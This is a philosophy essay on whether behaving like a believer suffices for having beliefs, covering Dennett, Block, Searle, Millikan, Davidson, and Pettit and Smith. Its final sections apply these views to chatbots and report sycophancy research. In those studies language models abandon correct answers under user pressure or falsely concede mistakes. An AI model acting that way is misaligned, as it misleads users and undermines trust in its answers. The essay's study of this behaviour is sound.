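People who watch the game soon start talking about things larger than single cells. A "glider" is a group of five cells whose shape reappears a little further along the diagonal every four steps, and an "eater" can destroy a glider that runs into it. No cell moves, but we can predict a great deal by talking about moving gliders, provided nothing gets in their way. Someone could even build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and eaters. It would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each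 cell were a millimetre wide.

An observer who wanted to know the chess program's next move could follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could work out White's best move and predict that. She might be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray group of cells might break part of the machine, but she would save an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we save about as much when we predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, without tracing the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

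### Two accounts of Ella

The shortest description isn't always the one we want. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot in picture E by assuming that the bars will continue, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown finds a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Brown might say that only his is, but Jones can reply that his own pattern takes much less work to use and also makes him rich.

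Dennett applies this to people with an example in which Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they sometimes make different predictions. When they do, each is sometimes right, and each attributes his failures to noise. Their overall records may be equally good, with no pattern in the failures that would help either man improve his account. Dennett says there may then be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. He thinks this could be true even if Brown correctly predicted that Ella would kill herself and Jones predicted that she would not.

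This is hard to accept. If Brown had said that Ella had a settled intention to die, and she then acted on it, most people would think he had understood her better than Jones had. Dennett agrees that the evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before she acted, but he denies that this refutes Jones's account as a whole, because Brown's account has failed elsewhere. He also allows that an account can be plainly wrong, for example if defending it requires more and more far-fetched stories. In *True Believers* he says that for people, unlike thermostats, we can practically ignore the possibility that two radically different accounts do equally well.

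### Realist, instrumentalist or behaviourist?

Dennett has sometimes sounded like an instrumentalist, someone who thinks talk of beliefs is useful for prediction but need not be true. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him describing an emerging consensus in 1987 that, "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". But in *True Believers* Dennett says that belief is perfectly objective, and in *Real Patterns* he defends what he calls a mild realism.

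Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity helps to explain why it falls over, though it isn't a part that we could cut out. He contrasts this with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett allows that the brain might contain such structures, but he thinks that the pattern in our behaviour that we describe by talking about beliefs would be real even if it didn't. Richard Rorty, at the other extreme, thinks that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Dennett answers that predictions based on beliefs are reliable enough to bet on, whereas people make money from astrological predictions only by selling them.

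Dennett ends by declining to say whether his view is realism or instrumentalism. Millhouse (2021) finds the extent of its realism unclear and proposes a more strongly realist test for whether a system contains a pattern, based on the length of the shortest program that could interpret the system as containing it. Dennett is probably best described as a realist about patterns in what people do who thinks these patterns sometimes leave open what a person believes.

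Although Dennett's test concerns behaviour, *Intentional Systems* argues against Skinner's behaviourism, which tried to do without beliefs and desires. Suppose we train a mouse to get food by taking four steps and pressing a bar with its nose, and we then move the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would stop after four steps and poke its nose into the air. We expect it to take a fifth step, because we think it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will get it. Dennett thinks Skinner's predictions succeeded because his experimental boxes left the animal only one sensible thing to do.

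Dennett still thinks that psychology should explain what happens inside the head. He says that anyone who describes part of the brain as reading a message has assumed some intelligence, and must then explain how something unintelligent could do the reading. The behaviourist reading is right, though, that he doesn't require two believers to be alike inside. In an example that Stich quotes, one robot works just as a woman called Mary does, while another produces the same actions through different computations. Dennett would ascribe the same beliefs to all three. That leaves him open to counterexamples in which something behaves like a believer for the wrong reasons, such as a machine that looks up all its answers.

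### Lemonade and bad arithmetic

The recipe predicts what a rational agent would do, but people are often irrational. Stich raises this objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted as Stich 2011). A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself, but nobody is like this. An astronaut may know that an asteroid is nearby and still forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. We often explain mistakes this way, but it makes no sense to say that a perfectly rational agent forgot to allow for something it knew.

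Dennett claimed in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or didn't want, and question their rationality only later. Stich thinks this is wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, he supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

Stich also doubts that evolution guarantees much rationality. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do best to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Natural selection would then favour a way of forming beliefs that produced mostly false ones.

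Dennett had already argued in 1971 against replacing perfect rationality with the reasoning that each person is actually capable of, using another example from chess. Suppose that a group of poor players make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. We would say that they are playing chess badly, not that they are playing a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. Likewise, Dennett thinks that people who contradict themselves are falling short of a standard that still applies to them. This explains why we criticise them, but it doesn't help us predict which mistakes they will make. He later accepted that we also rely on what we have learned about people's habits, but insisted that this knowledge only supplements the assumption of rationality.

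Stich proposes that we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal. He gives the example of Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, remembers the instruction and is paying attention, but says it just never occurred to him to give the order. We find this much harder to believe than a mistake in arithmetic, though both are failures to draw a simple conclusion. Stich can explain the difference, since we make mistakes in arithmetic ourselves but can't imagine making Otto's.

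In "Making Sense of Ourselves", also published in 1981, Dennett returned to the lemonade stand. We expect the boy to be embarrassed and hand over the two cents if we point out his mistake, because we take him to be mostly rational. Dennett doubted that there was an exact answer to what the boy believed when he made the mistake. He is right that we couldn't make sense of it without assuming that the boy was getting much else right. But "he's bad at sums" is still a good explanation, and it lets us predict that he will get the next customer's change wrong too. The intentional stance seems to need a general presumption of rationality, which we can correct as we learn which mistakes someone tends to make, but not the perfect rationality Dennett started from.

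The two accounts differ on machines. On Stich's account, the less a robot's mistakes resembled ours, the harder we would find it to say what it believed, even if we could predict its behavior very well. On Dennett's, strange mistakes would matter only if they made the robot's behavior harder to predict.

### Counterfeit people

Dennett, who died in April 2024, wrote about language models in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay published in the *Atlantic* in May 2023. He warned that we naturally take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly to us, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist. He compared passing off such systems as people to passing counterfeit money, and he wanted laws against both making and distributing counterfeit people.

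This is consistent with Dennett's earlier willingness to grant beliefs to thermostats. In 1971 he had already said that we can treat a chess computer as having beliefs and desires without deciding whether it is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. A chatbot could therefore pass his test for having beliefs and still be a counterfeit person.

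## Is behaving like a believer enough to be one?

Dennett would count many things besides people as believers, and so would Jackson and Pettit. They would probably agree about most of the dogs and robots anyone is likely to meet, but they disagree about why these things count. Dennett thinks that having beliefs just is being predictable from the intentional stance. Jackson and Pettit think that acting in every way as though one had beliefs is overwhelming evidence of having them, but isn't the same thing. Similarly, a line of footprints in the snow is overwhelming evidence that someone walked past, but the footprints could have been faked.

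They therefore reject the instrumentalism that some of Dennett's writing suggests. His later claim that beliefs are real patterns doesn't end the dispute, because he means patterns in behaviour. He expects anything that passes his test to be complicated inside, and he thinks that once it has passed, we will try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, but he doesn't require any particular inner organisation. Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne called his view logical behaviourism, and he replied to them in *Get Real*.

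To decide between the two views, we need something that behaves like a believer but has the wrong kind of internal workings. Nobody has found one, so philosophers have invented hypothetical examples.

### A body run from Mars

In 1983 Christopher Peacocke imagined a Martian marionette, a human body with no brain that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer holds a vast but finite list of what a typical human with a given past would do in response to each stimulus, so if we ignore the signal delay, the body behaves in any situation just as a person would. If it gets up from the sofa and goes to the fridge, you could have predicted this by supposing that it wanted a beer. Peacocke says that it has no beliefs or desires at all.

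Jackson and Pettit use the case to show that behaviour isn't enough. On their view, the body has no beliefs because nothing in it plays the roles that folk psychology gives to beliefs. A receiver that passes on instructions doesn't retain what you said about Saturday's party or combine it with a wish to go.

This seems right, but it isn't clear how much the distance matters. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that the computer's location hardly matters to a functionalist. An android whose computer is outside its body and communicates with it by radio can still have a mind, provided the computer does what a brain does. So if the computer on Mars worked like a brain, a functionalist could say that the body and the computer together made up a believer, even though they were on different planets. If Martians chose every movement instead, the beliefs behind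 the walk to the fridge would be the Martians'.

Dennett could accept much of this. Someone who treated the body alone as the agent would predict it well until the Martians stopped controlling it. Someone who knew about the Martians would do better, so the most predictive interpretation would make them the agents and the body their puppet. But Peacocke's computer has a list of prepared responses. It doesn't work like a brain, and no Martians make its decisions, so Dennett can't deal with this case by looking for an agent at the other end of the radio link.

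### The machine that looks everything up

The machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) also uses prepared responses, but nobody controls it remotely. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them.

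The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever the judge types, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. By "intelligence" he means having any thought or reason at all. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to Jones, who isn't good at chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

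A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers never hear them, and the machine would still reply if they had all died before the test began. So the machine itself has the capacity to reply sensibly, and Block concludes that this capacity isn't enough for intelligence.

Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge uses only 1,000 different words and every remark is 20 words long. That allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible remarks. Most are gibberish, but the machine needs a stored reply to each, so the first exchange takes 10⁶⁰ entries. The second takes an entry for every pair of remarks, which is 10⁶⁰ × 10⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

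Block gives a lower estimate, which counts only 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and assumes that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. This still gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He mentions a smaller design, a branching tree with one reply to each of the judge's remarks. If the judge types half the sentences, the tree ends in (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

Block thinks none of this matters. His opponents claim to say what intelligence *is*, and a case that makes sense can refute such a claim even if it could never occur. He adds that a machine needn't be perfect to match a person, because people misread things and get bored. A few stored trees plus some conversational tricks might do as well as most of us. (He has in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from 1966, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father".)

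The size matters a great deal, however, if we want to know what an actual machine is doing. Looking up answers works well for small tasks. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 needs 100 million entries, which would fit on a cheap memory chip, so correct answers wouldn't show that a device adds. Chess programs look up their moves when only a few pieces are left. But no machine can store a separate answer for every possible remark in an open conversation. A network with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers has far too few for even the first exchange above. If it keeps giving sensible answers to remarks that nobody has made before, it must be reusing what it has stored in some way that works for new cases. That doesn't show that it has beliefs, but it helps explain how behaviour can be such good evidence of beliefs without being the same thing as having them.

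To explain what the machine lacks, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson extend Block's idea to a whole life. They imagine a copy of a man called Jones. A chip controls the copy's every movement, using a list of Jones's responses to anything that could happen to him in 150 years. In Jones, later thoughts come from earlier ones. If he believes that there will be no beer if the shop is shut, and then learns that the shop is shut, the two beliefs tend to cause a third, that there will be no beer. Nothing like this happens in the copy, because events only determine which entry the chip reads next, and the contents of every entry were set from the start.

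A single error would affect Jones and the copy differently. Suppose you tell Jones that the party is at Anna's, and he mishears it as "Ben's". He will then turn up at Ben's, tell others to go there and look for a bus that way. If "Anna's" were misprinted as "Ben's" in one entry of the copy's table, the copy would say "Ben's" in that one conversation and "Anna's" in all the others. Its place in the table does record what you told it, but it has no single state that these different actions depend on.

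Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude that the copy doesn't fill the folk roles, because everyone takes it for granted that beliefs lead to other beliefs. They acknowledge relying on the intuition that the copy has no thoughts, so their diagnosis won't persuade someone who doesn't share that intuition. But the diagnosis also fits much more ordinary cases, such as a person who can give square roots only by looking them up.

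By Dennett's test the machine is a believer, because we could predict its behavior as well as Aunt Bertha's. Dennett might reply that his test is for things that could exist. Jackson and Pettit could accept that, because the test would then be a very reliable way of finding believers rather than an account of what believing is. Some AI researchers might prefer to amend the definition of intelligence to giving sensible responses without an impossibly large search. Block answers that this adds a condition about what goes on inside, which is what he was arguing for.

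### Whose meaning is it?

John Searle doubted that any program, however it worked, could be enough for understanding. In 1980 he described a man in a room who answers Chinese questions by following a rule book written in English. Chinese readers find his answers intelligent, but the characters are just squiggles to him.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese, not even Tex and the book together. The room responds only to words, and can't do anything appropriate with a book or a fridge. They reach the opposite conclusion if the room controls a robot, called Lin, that gets about as a Cantonese-speaking woman would. Lin can believe she is entering Kowloon even though Tex, in a laboratory in Dallas, doesn't know Kowloon exists. Searle denied that adding a robot would help, since Tex would only have more squiggles to deal with.

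A distinction between original and derived intentionality, or aboutness, underlies this question. The marks in an encyclopedia article are about beer only because people use them to write about beer, so their meaning is derived. A person's thought about beer seems to be about beer without anyone interpreting it, so its meaning is original. Searle held that computers have only derived intentionality.

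Dennett's reply begins with the "two-bitser", a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts it into a state that we can read as "this is a quarter". When a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, it has made a mistake. Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. If a local drinks company chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, the same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa" and an American quarter causes a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

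Searle could agree, because he thinks the machine's states don't really mean anything. But Dennett holds that our own case is no different. He asks you to imagine building a robot to keep your sleeping body safe until 2401, because you want to see the twenty-fifth century. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make deals with other robots, and it may pursue projects you would have hated. If artefacts have only derived meaning, the robot's plans have only derived meaning too, because you built it for your own purposes. But evolution built us, in effect, to preserve our genes, so by the same reasoning our plans get their meaning from our genes.

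*Defending Non-Derived Content (2006)* argues that Dennett has not shown that the meaning of our thoughts is borrowed. He compares genes to people with purposes, though he says himself that genes have none. The robot might inherit meaning from your plans for it, but we can't inherit meaning from something that never meant anything. Evolution may explain how our thoughts came to be about things, but that would make their meaning natural without making it borrowed. Still, if a process with no purposes can produce original meaning, Searle needs to explain why engineering never could. He thought brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program, but he didn't say what these powers are.

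### Does a belief need a history?

Fred Dretske thought that a machine could acquire original meaning by learning from its surroundings, but would not have it when first built. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken, and he joked about a whistle blowing at the end of practice. Engineers usually do stop training a neural network at a definite moment, which could serve as Dretske's line, but this does not yet explain why meaning should start there.

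Ruth Millikan looks further back, to evolutionary history. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Millikan thinks brain states can represent things, and misrepresent them, because they too have functions that come from natural selection.

An obvious objection is that evolution can't have given a belief about a fridge its function, because none of our ancestors had a fridge. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, says many people are surprised that something quite new can have a function defined by evolutionary history. If a chameleon's colouring evolved to match whatever the animal is sitting on, then the pattern it takes on when sitting on a tablecloth has the function of matching the tablecloth, though no chameleon has met one before. Likewise,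 evolution could have produced a general mechanism for forming beliefs, which gives a function to a new belief about a fridge.

Dennett agrees that functions depend on selection but denies that they determine exactly what a state means. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, did its eye mistakenly signal "fly", or did it correctly signal "small dark moving thing"? He thinks the only answer may be whichever interpretation makes the best sense of what the signal is for.

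Davidson published a harder case for Millikan in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact copy of Davidson. The copy goes to his house and starts writing philosophy. It has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's view it has no beliefs. Davidson also denied that it had thoughts, because it had never learned its words from the things they stand for. Dennett should count the copy as a believer, and so should a functionalist who cares only about what its states do.

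Jackson and Pettit don't have to take sides. They would add a clause to each premise of their argument for beliefs. The first becomes the claim that anyone whose states fill the folk roles *and have the right history* has beliefs and desires, and the second the claim that we are sometimes in such states. Since we have excellent evidence that we evolved, the conclusion is about as secure as before.

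But the clause matters for anything that lacks our history. If the copy complained that Davidson's fridge was empty and went to the shop, most of us would find it very odd to say that it didn't want anything. History seems more useful for explaining what a state is about than for deciding whether something has beliefs. Anyone who insists on the clause must also decide whether training a neural network counts as selection. Training keeps the changes that reduce errors, as evolution keeps the changes that help animals reproduce, but the network leaves no offspring and its trainers choose what counts as an error.

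### A dog under the wrong tree

Davidson argued in the 1970s and 1980s that only a creature with language can have beliefs, which rules out much more than swamp creatures. To have a belief, he thought, you must understand that you could be wrong, which requires the concept of a belief. He also thought we get the idea of being right or wrong about a shared world only by talking to one another.

The usual counterexample comes from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat runs up a maple instead. The dog barks up the oak, and we say it believes that the cat went up that tree. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oldest tree in sight. If nothing in the dog's behaviour could settle such questions, he sees little reason to credit it with a belief that has a definite content.

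These questions show that our words fit the dog poorly, but it could still have a belief. If the cat meows in the maple and the dog runs to the tree, something in the dog has changed, and because the dog wants the cat, that change affects where it goes. We have the same trouble with people. A woman who believes there is beer in the fridge may have no view about whether it contains a fermented drink.

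Davidson's demand that a believer have the concept of belief faces a worse problem with children. If Perner is right that the three-year-olds who fail the test about Maxi's chocolate don't yet understand false belief, Davidson's condition would leave them without beliefs. Yet they can tell you where the chocolate is and will go and get it. Davidson could say that they have part of the concept, or that beliefs come gradually, but then it is hard to see why a dog couldn't have part of what they have. His condition fits believers who think about their own beliefs much better than it fits believers in general.

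### Too many minds or too few

Each extra condition for being a believer rules out some unwanted cases but risks ruling out plausible ones too. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. He argues that functional definitions tend to be one or the other.

In Block's best-known example of liberalism, the population of China does the work of a brain. Each person plays one neuron, phoning others when certain calls come in, and the whole network controls a robot by radio. If the pattern of calls matches the pattern of signals in your brain, a functionalist has to say that the network has your beliefs. In *The China Brain*, Block doubts that the network has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything. He doesn't object that it would be slow, since there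 might be intelligent beings so slow that we could talk to them only by using time-lapse films.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson set feelings aside and say that the network has beliefs. They think it seems mindless only because it is too big for us to see as one thing. A philosopher the size of a microbe, travelling through your brain, might see only widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals and wrongly conclude that nobody was thinking. This reply is reasonable because the network's later states depend on its earlier ones, as ours do and the look-up machine's did not.

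The same reply applies to another of Block's machines, a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block thinks the computer is only calculating particles, even when it imitates you doing philosophy, but a functionalist has no obvious reason to agree.

Chauvinism is mainly a problem for psychofunctionalism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then learn that their minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps we reason directly in our own language, while they first translate everything into an artificial one. It would be absurd to conclude that they had never had a thought. Block says that his argument against the look-up machine doesn't commit him to that conclusion, because it rules out one way of producing behaviour without requiring ours.

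Functionalists also have to decide how to describe a system's inputs and outputs. If they describe them as nerve impulses, nothing without nerves can have beliefs. If they describe them only as numbers, Block suggests that a rich man could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits matched the pattern of someone's mind, and the economy would then count as having a mind. Commonsense functionalists avoid both results by using everyday descriptions, such as facing a fridge and walking to it. They must then account for someone who can't walk, perhaps by asking what her states would cause if they were connected to a working body. For beliefs and desires, at least, commonsense functionalism is therefore more open to the charge of liberalism than of chauvinism. That charge depends largely on intuitions about systems nobody has encountered.

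Not all these philosophers discussed every case in the table below, so some verdicts are inferences from their views. The neural network in the last column has learned to hold a conversation.

| View | What it requires | Thermostat | Dog | Martian-run body | Look-up machine | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Behaviour that we can predict well from the intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes, unless treating Martians as the agents predicts more | Yes, if it could exist | Yes, if the stance predicts it well |
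| Jackson and Pettit | Inner states that fill the folk roles | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, if its states fill the roles |
| Psychofunctionalism | Inner states that fill the roles a scientific psychology discovers | No | Yes, if its psychology is enough like ours | No | No | Only if it works enough like us |
| Searle | Original meaning, which no program provides by itself | No | Yes | No | No | No, if running a program is all it does |
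| Millikan | States whose functions come from a history of selection | No | Yes | No | No | Depends on whether training counts as selection |
| Davidson | Language, the concept of belief, and words learned from the things they stand for | No | No | No | No | Doubtful, if it learned its words only from text |

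## What do Pettit and Smith add about reasons and conversation?

The woman who gets up for a beer is probably thinking that the evening is hot and a beer would be refreshing, rather than thinking about her desires. In *Backgrounding Desire*, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (1990) argue that a desire still lies behind what she does, but that she needn't consider it when she decides what to do.

Pettit and Smith discuss two accounts of what happens when someone acts. On the intentional conception, which is roughly Davidson's, beliefs and desires cause every action and also rationalise it, showing what made it sensible from the agent's point of view. On the deliberative conception, an agent normally chooses an option for some property that seems to justify choosing it, such as being refreshing. Pettit and Smith think both accounts are correct. The two can look like rivals because, when a woman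 walks to the fridge for a beer, the first explains her walk by a state she is in and the second by something about the beer.

### Does every action need a desire?

They argue in three steps that desire is always present:

1. Someone who has a motivating reason to do something has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes will achieve it.
3. To be disposed in this way is to have a desire.

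A motivating reason is one that can explain why a person acts. A reason that justifies acting might not motivate her. Many people, for example, have good reason to exercise but aren't moved to do it. The woman's belief that there is beer in the fridge doesn't give her a goal by itself, since she could have the same belief if she planned to pour the beer down the sink. The third step draws on Smith's account of desire as a state that disposes people to change the world. Sobel and Copp object to that account as a definition of desire, but their objections don't refute the step, which requires only that a state counts as a desire if it keeps someone working towards a goal.

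This argument answers part of McGinn's objection. Pettit and Smith don't claim here that belief and desire are sufficient for action, so people too lazy to fetch the beer they want aren't counterexamples. McGinn also argues that belief and desire aren't necessary, because people also act on moral judgements, vivid mental images and fits of jealousy. Someone who imagines jumping off a high building may feel an urge to jump. But an urge to jump is a disposition to jump, so Pettit and Smith can call it a desire. They can say the same about a man who smokes against his better judgement, because something still disposed him to light the cigarette.

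McGinn complains that philosophers use "desire" far too loosely when they reply like this. The loose use does make the claim less exciting. If a woman visits her aunt purely out of duty, she "desires" to visit her only in the sense that visiting her is her goal. But Pettit and Smith don't need a stronger sense of the word.

McGinn's better examples are humming and pulling one's earlobe. If a man has no goal in pulling his earlobe, the first step doesn't apply to him, and the argument can't show that he had a desire. So the argument supports the intentional conception only for things people do for a reason. McGinn himself says the man willed the movement, though he admits that the will is a mystery. His account covers both the earlobe and the beer examples, but it doesn't explain why the woman went to the fridge and not to the balcony.

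### Background and foreground

A desire is in the background of a decision if it is part of what moves the agent. It is also in the foreground if she considers the fact that she has it and treats that fact as helping to justify what she does. Pettit and Smith hold that desire is always in the background but need not be in the foreground.

The woman who thinks only that a beer would be refreshing has her desire in the background. Someone whose craving for a beer keeps interrupting her work, and who finally drinks one to get rid of the craving, has her desire in the foreground. If a pill would remove the craving, she could take that instead. The pill would be no use to the first woman, who was not trying to do anything about her desire.

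Beliefs work in much the same way. Someone who goes to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it is usually thinking about the fridge, not her belief.

The distinction also shows what is wrong with a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. According to the argument, people always act on their own desires, so they must always be trying to satisfy themselves. But a woman who carries her neighbour's shopping because he has broken his leg is thinking about his leg. Her desire to help him moves her, but satisfying that desire is not her aim.

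Pettit and Smith remark that the intentional conception would serve their purposes even if it were only a "useful fiction", as Dennett might have it. This is a much weaker claim than the one Pettit defended with Jackson the same year, that people really are in states that fill the folk roles. The deliberative conception doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because the woman can choose the beer for being refreshing whether her desire is real or fictional. But a fictional desire couldn't cause her to get off the sofa. Saying that it was in the background would then describe how an observer makes sense of her.

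### Arguing with someone

Suppose your flatmate says there is beer in the fridge and you have just looked and seen none. You tell her so. You expect her either to change her mind or to tell you something you missed, such as that the bottles are behind the milk. In *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996), Pettit and Smith ask what you assume about her when you argue with her like this. They call it taking the conversational stance, which means treating someone as a partner in argument who can recognise and respond to reasons. You assume three things:

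1. Norms apply to what she believes, so that there are things she ought to believe and things she ought not to believe.
2. She can recognise what those norms require.
3. She can respond to them by changing what she believes.

The only part of this you assume about a clock is that it is right often enough to use. If the kitchen clock is ten minutes fast, you reset it instead of showing it evidence. You can use a person the same way. If your neighbour always leaves for work at eight, you can tell the time by when she leaves. You can even use her beliefs this way, taking an umbrella whenever she does without caring why she expects rain. You start to treat her as a partner in conversation when you ask her why and are ready to tell her that the forecast has changed.

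Someone taking the intentional stance also makes assumptions about what a person ought to believe, but uses them to predict her. In conversation, you can tell her that she is wrong. You assume only that she can come to believe what she ought to when shown the evidence, not that she already does.

Pettit and Smith extend this to desire. If your flatmate is about to drive home and reaches for another beer, you might tell her she shouldn't have it. You assume that there are things she ought and ought not to want, that she can see this, and that seeing it can affect what she wants and does. She may agree and drink the beer anyway, but that doesn't end the conversation, because people can fail to do what they are capable of doing.

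Pettit and Smith then argue that anyone who meets the conditions is free and responsible. Suppose someone ought to have believed that the road was icy, could have recognised that she ought to, and could have responded to that recognition. Then she could have believed otherwise, so we can hold her responsible for believing that the road was safe. This freedom doesn't include being able to believe whatever you like. Nobody can look into an empty fridge and decide to believe that it is full, and anyone who could would be a worse partner in argument.

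It is hard to distinguish someone who could have responded from someone who couldn't, since both failed to. Smith returned to this problem in "Rational Capacities" (2003), where he suggests looking at a range of similar possible cases. If she would have noticed the ice had the light been slightly different, or had someone mentioned the temperature, then she probably had the capacity and didn't use it. If she would have missed it in nearly all such cases, she probably lacked the capacity. This gives us something to test, though it leaves open how similar the cases must be.

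### How talking might make a mind

Pettit later came to think that conversation helps to create such capacities. In *When Minds Converse*, Pettit (2025) argues that six characteristically human capacities, including judgement and reasoning, begin as social skills that we learn by talking to one another and then use on ourselves. He presents this as a thought experiment about "humanoids", creatures much like us who depend heavily on one another and have just acquired a simple language.

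Pettit described its first stage in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. One humanoid asks another, who is standing on higher ground, what animal is in the distance. The second looks and says that it is a lion. She has informed both her companion and herself, since she might not have looked without the question. Sooner or later, she will ask herself such questions when she is alone. Pettit calls this thinking, by which he means making a deliberate effort to form a belief. He believes that other animals update their beliefs all the time but don't make this effort.

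Suppose one humanoid says that the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle it, so each has to find evidence that will convince the other. In a review of the book, O'Madagain (2026) describes an experiment that partly supports this story. Children aged three and five saw two pieces of evidence, sometimes conflicting, about where a marble was. When the evidence conflicted, the three-year-olds didn't look for more and went with whatever they had seen last. But they were significantly more likely to check when another child chose a different place.

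Great apes, by contrast, looked for more information when their own evidence conflicted, and largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that disagreement may be how young humans come to weigh evidence, but that it can't be the only way for a creature to do so. An animal that double-checks before chasing prey will catch more, whether or not others disagree with it. Pettit could answer that an ape that checks again is not yet making a judgement in his sense, and O'Madagain leaves open how sophisticated these abilities are.

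The book also adds to the 1996 account of responsibility. In the interview, Pettit distinguishes three ways of telling someone what you will do. If you say "I think I intend to come" and then stay at home, you can say that you must have misread your own mind. If you say "I'll be there", you give up that excuse but can still say you changed your mind. If you promise to come, you give up both excuses. People give up these excuses so that others will rely on what they say. They also encourage one another beforehand ("you can tell the truth") and complain afterwards ("you could have told the truth"). On this account, to say that someone could have done better is partly to continue treating her as someone who can respond to encouragement.

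### Can you argue with a chatbot?

Pettit and Smith wrote about people, so applying their three conditions to chatbots goes beyond their papers.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text and usually trained further to act as an assistant. Norms apply to its answers in the sense that it ought to say that seven sixes are forty-two, just as a clock ought to show the right time. Pettit and Smith's norms apply to beliefs, so a chatbot meets their condition only if it has beliefs. We can still ask whether its answers change as they would if it recognised reasons and responded to them.

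What a chatbot says about its mistakes is poor evidence that it recognises them, because it will often reply "You're right, I made a mistake" when it made none. Conceding when the user is right and holding firm when the user is wrong would be better evidence.

Some philosophers would deny that chatbots are partners in conversation even then. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to argue that a chatbot adapts to what users type without reflecting on the norms it follows or changing course in light of them. This is close to saying that it can't recognise what norms require. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that cooperative speakers respect one another, and that we owe respect to anyone who respects us. We don't owe language models this respect, he says, so they are not cooperative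 speakers. A model could meet all three of Pettit and Smith's conditions and still not be a cooperative speaker in this sense, because a debating opponent can follow your reasons without respecting you.

### Good reasons and mere pressure

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user at the expense of sound judgement. *Challenging the Evaluator*, a 2025 paper, compares several ways of disputing a model's answer. Rebuttals that gave more of the reasoning were more persuasive, but a casual one with little reasoning, the "Sure Rebuttal", still succeeded 84.5% of the time on average.

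*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides the problem into two requirements. A model is *pressure-independent* if a user's claim to authority doesn't change its answers. It is *evidence-responsive* if its answers change when the evidence it is given changes. A model that ignored everything it was told would be pressure-independent, but arguing with it would be useless. Evidence-responsiveness is weaker than what Pettit and Smith ask for, because a model whose answers moved away from the truth whenever it was given good evidence would still be evidence-responsive.

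Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested how well models resist pressure to change their answers. They asked eight current models 200 questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After each answer, a scripted user pushed a different answer for three more turns, sometimes only repeating it and sometimes adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal. Two other models graded the 103,939 replies.

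The models ended up accepting the user's wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. For logic puzzles, the rate depended on how hard the answer was to refute. It was 6.4% when a single clue ruled the answer out and 29.7% when refuting it meant combining at least four clues. On these harder puzzles, the models accepted the wrong answer 35.5% of the time if they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% if they could. When two of the models also took the test with maximum reasoning, their rates on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

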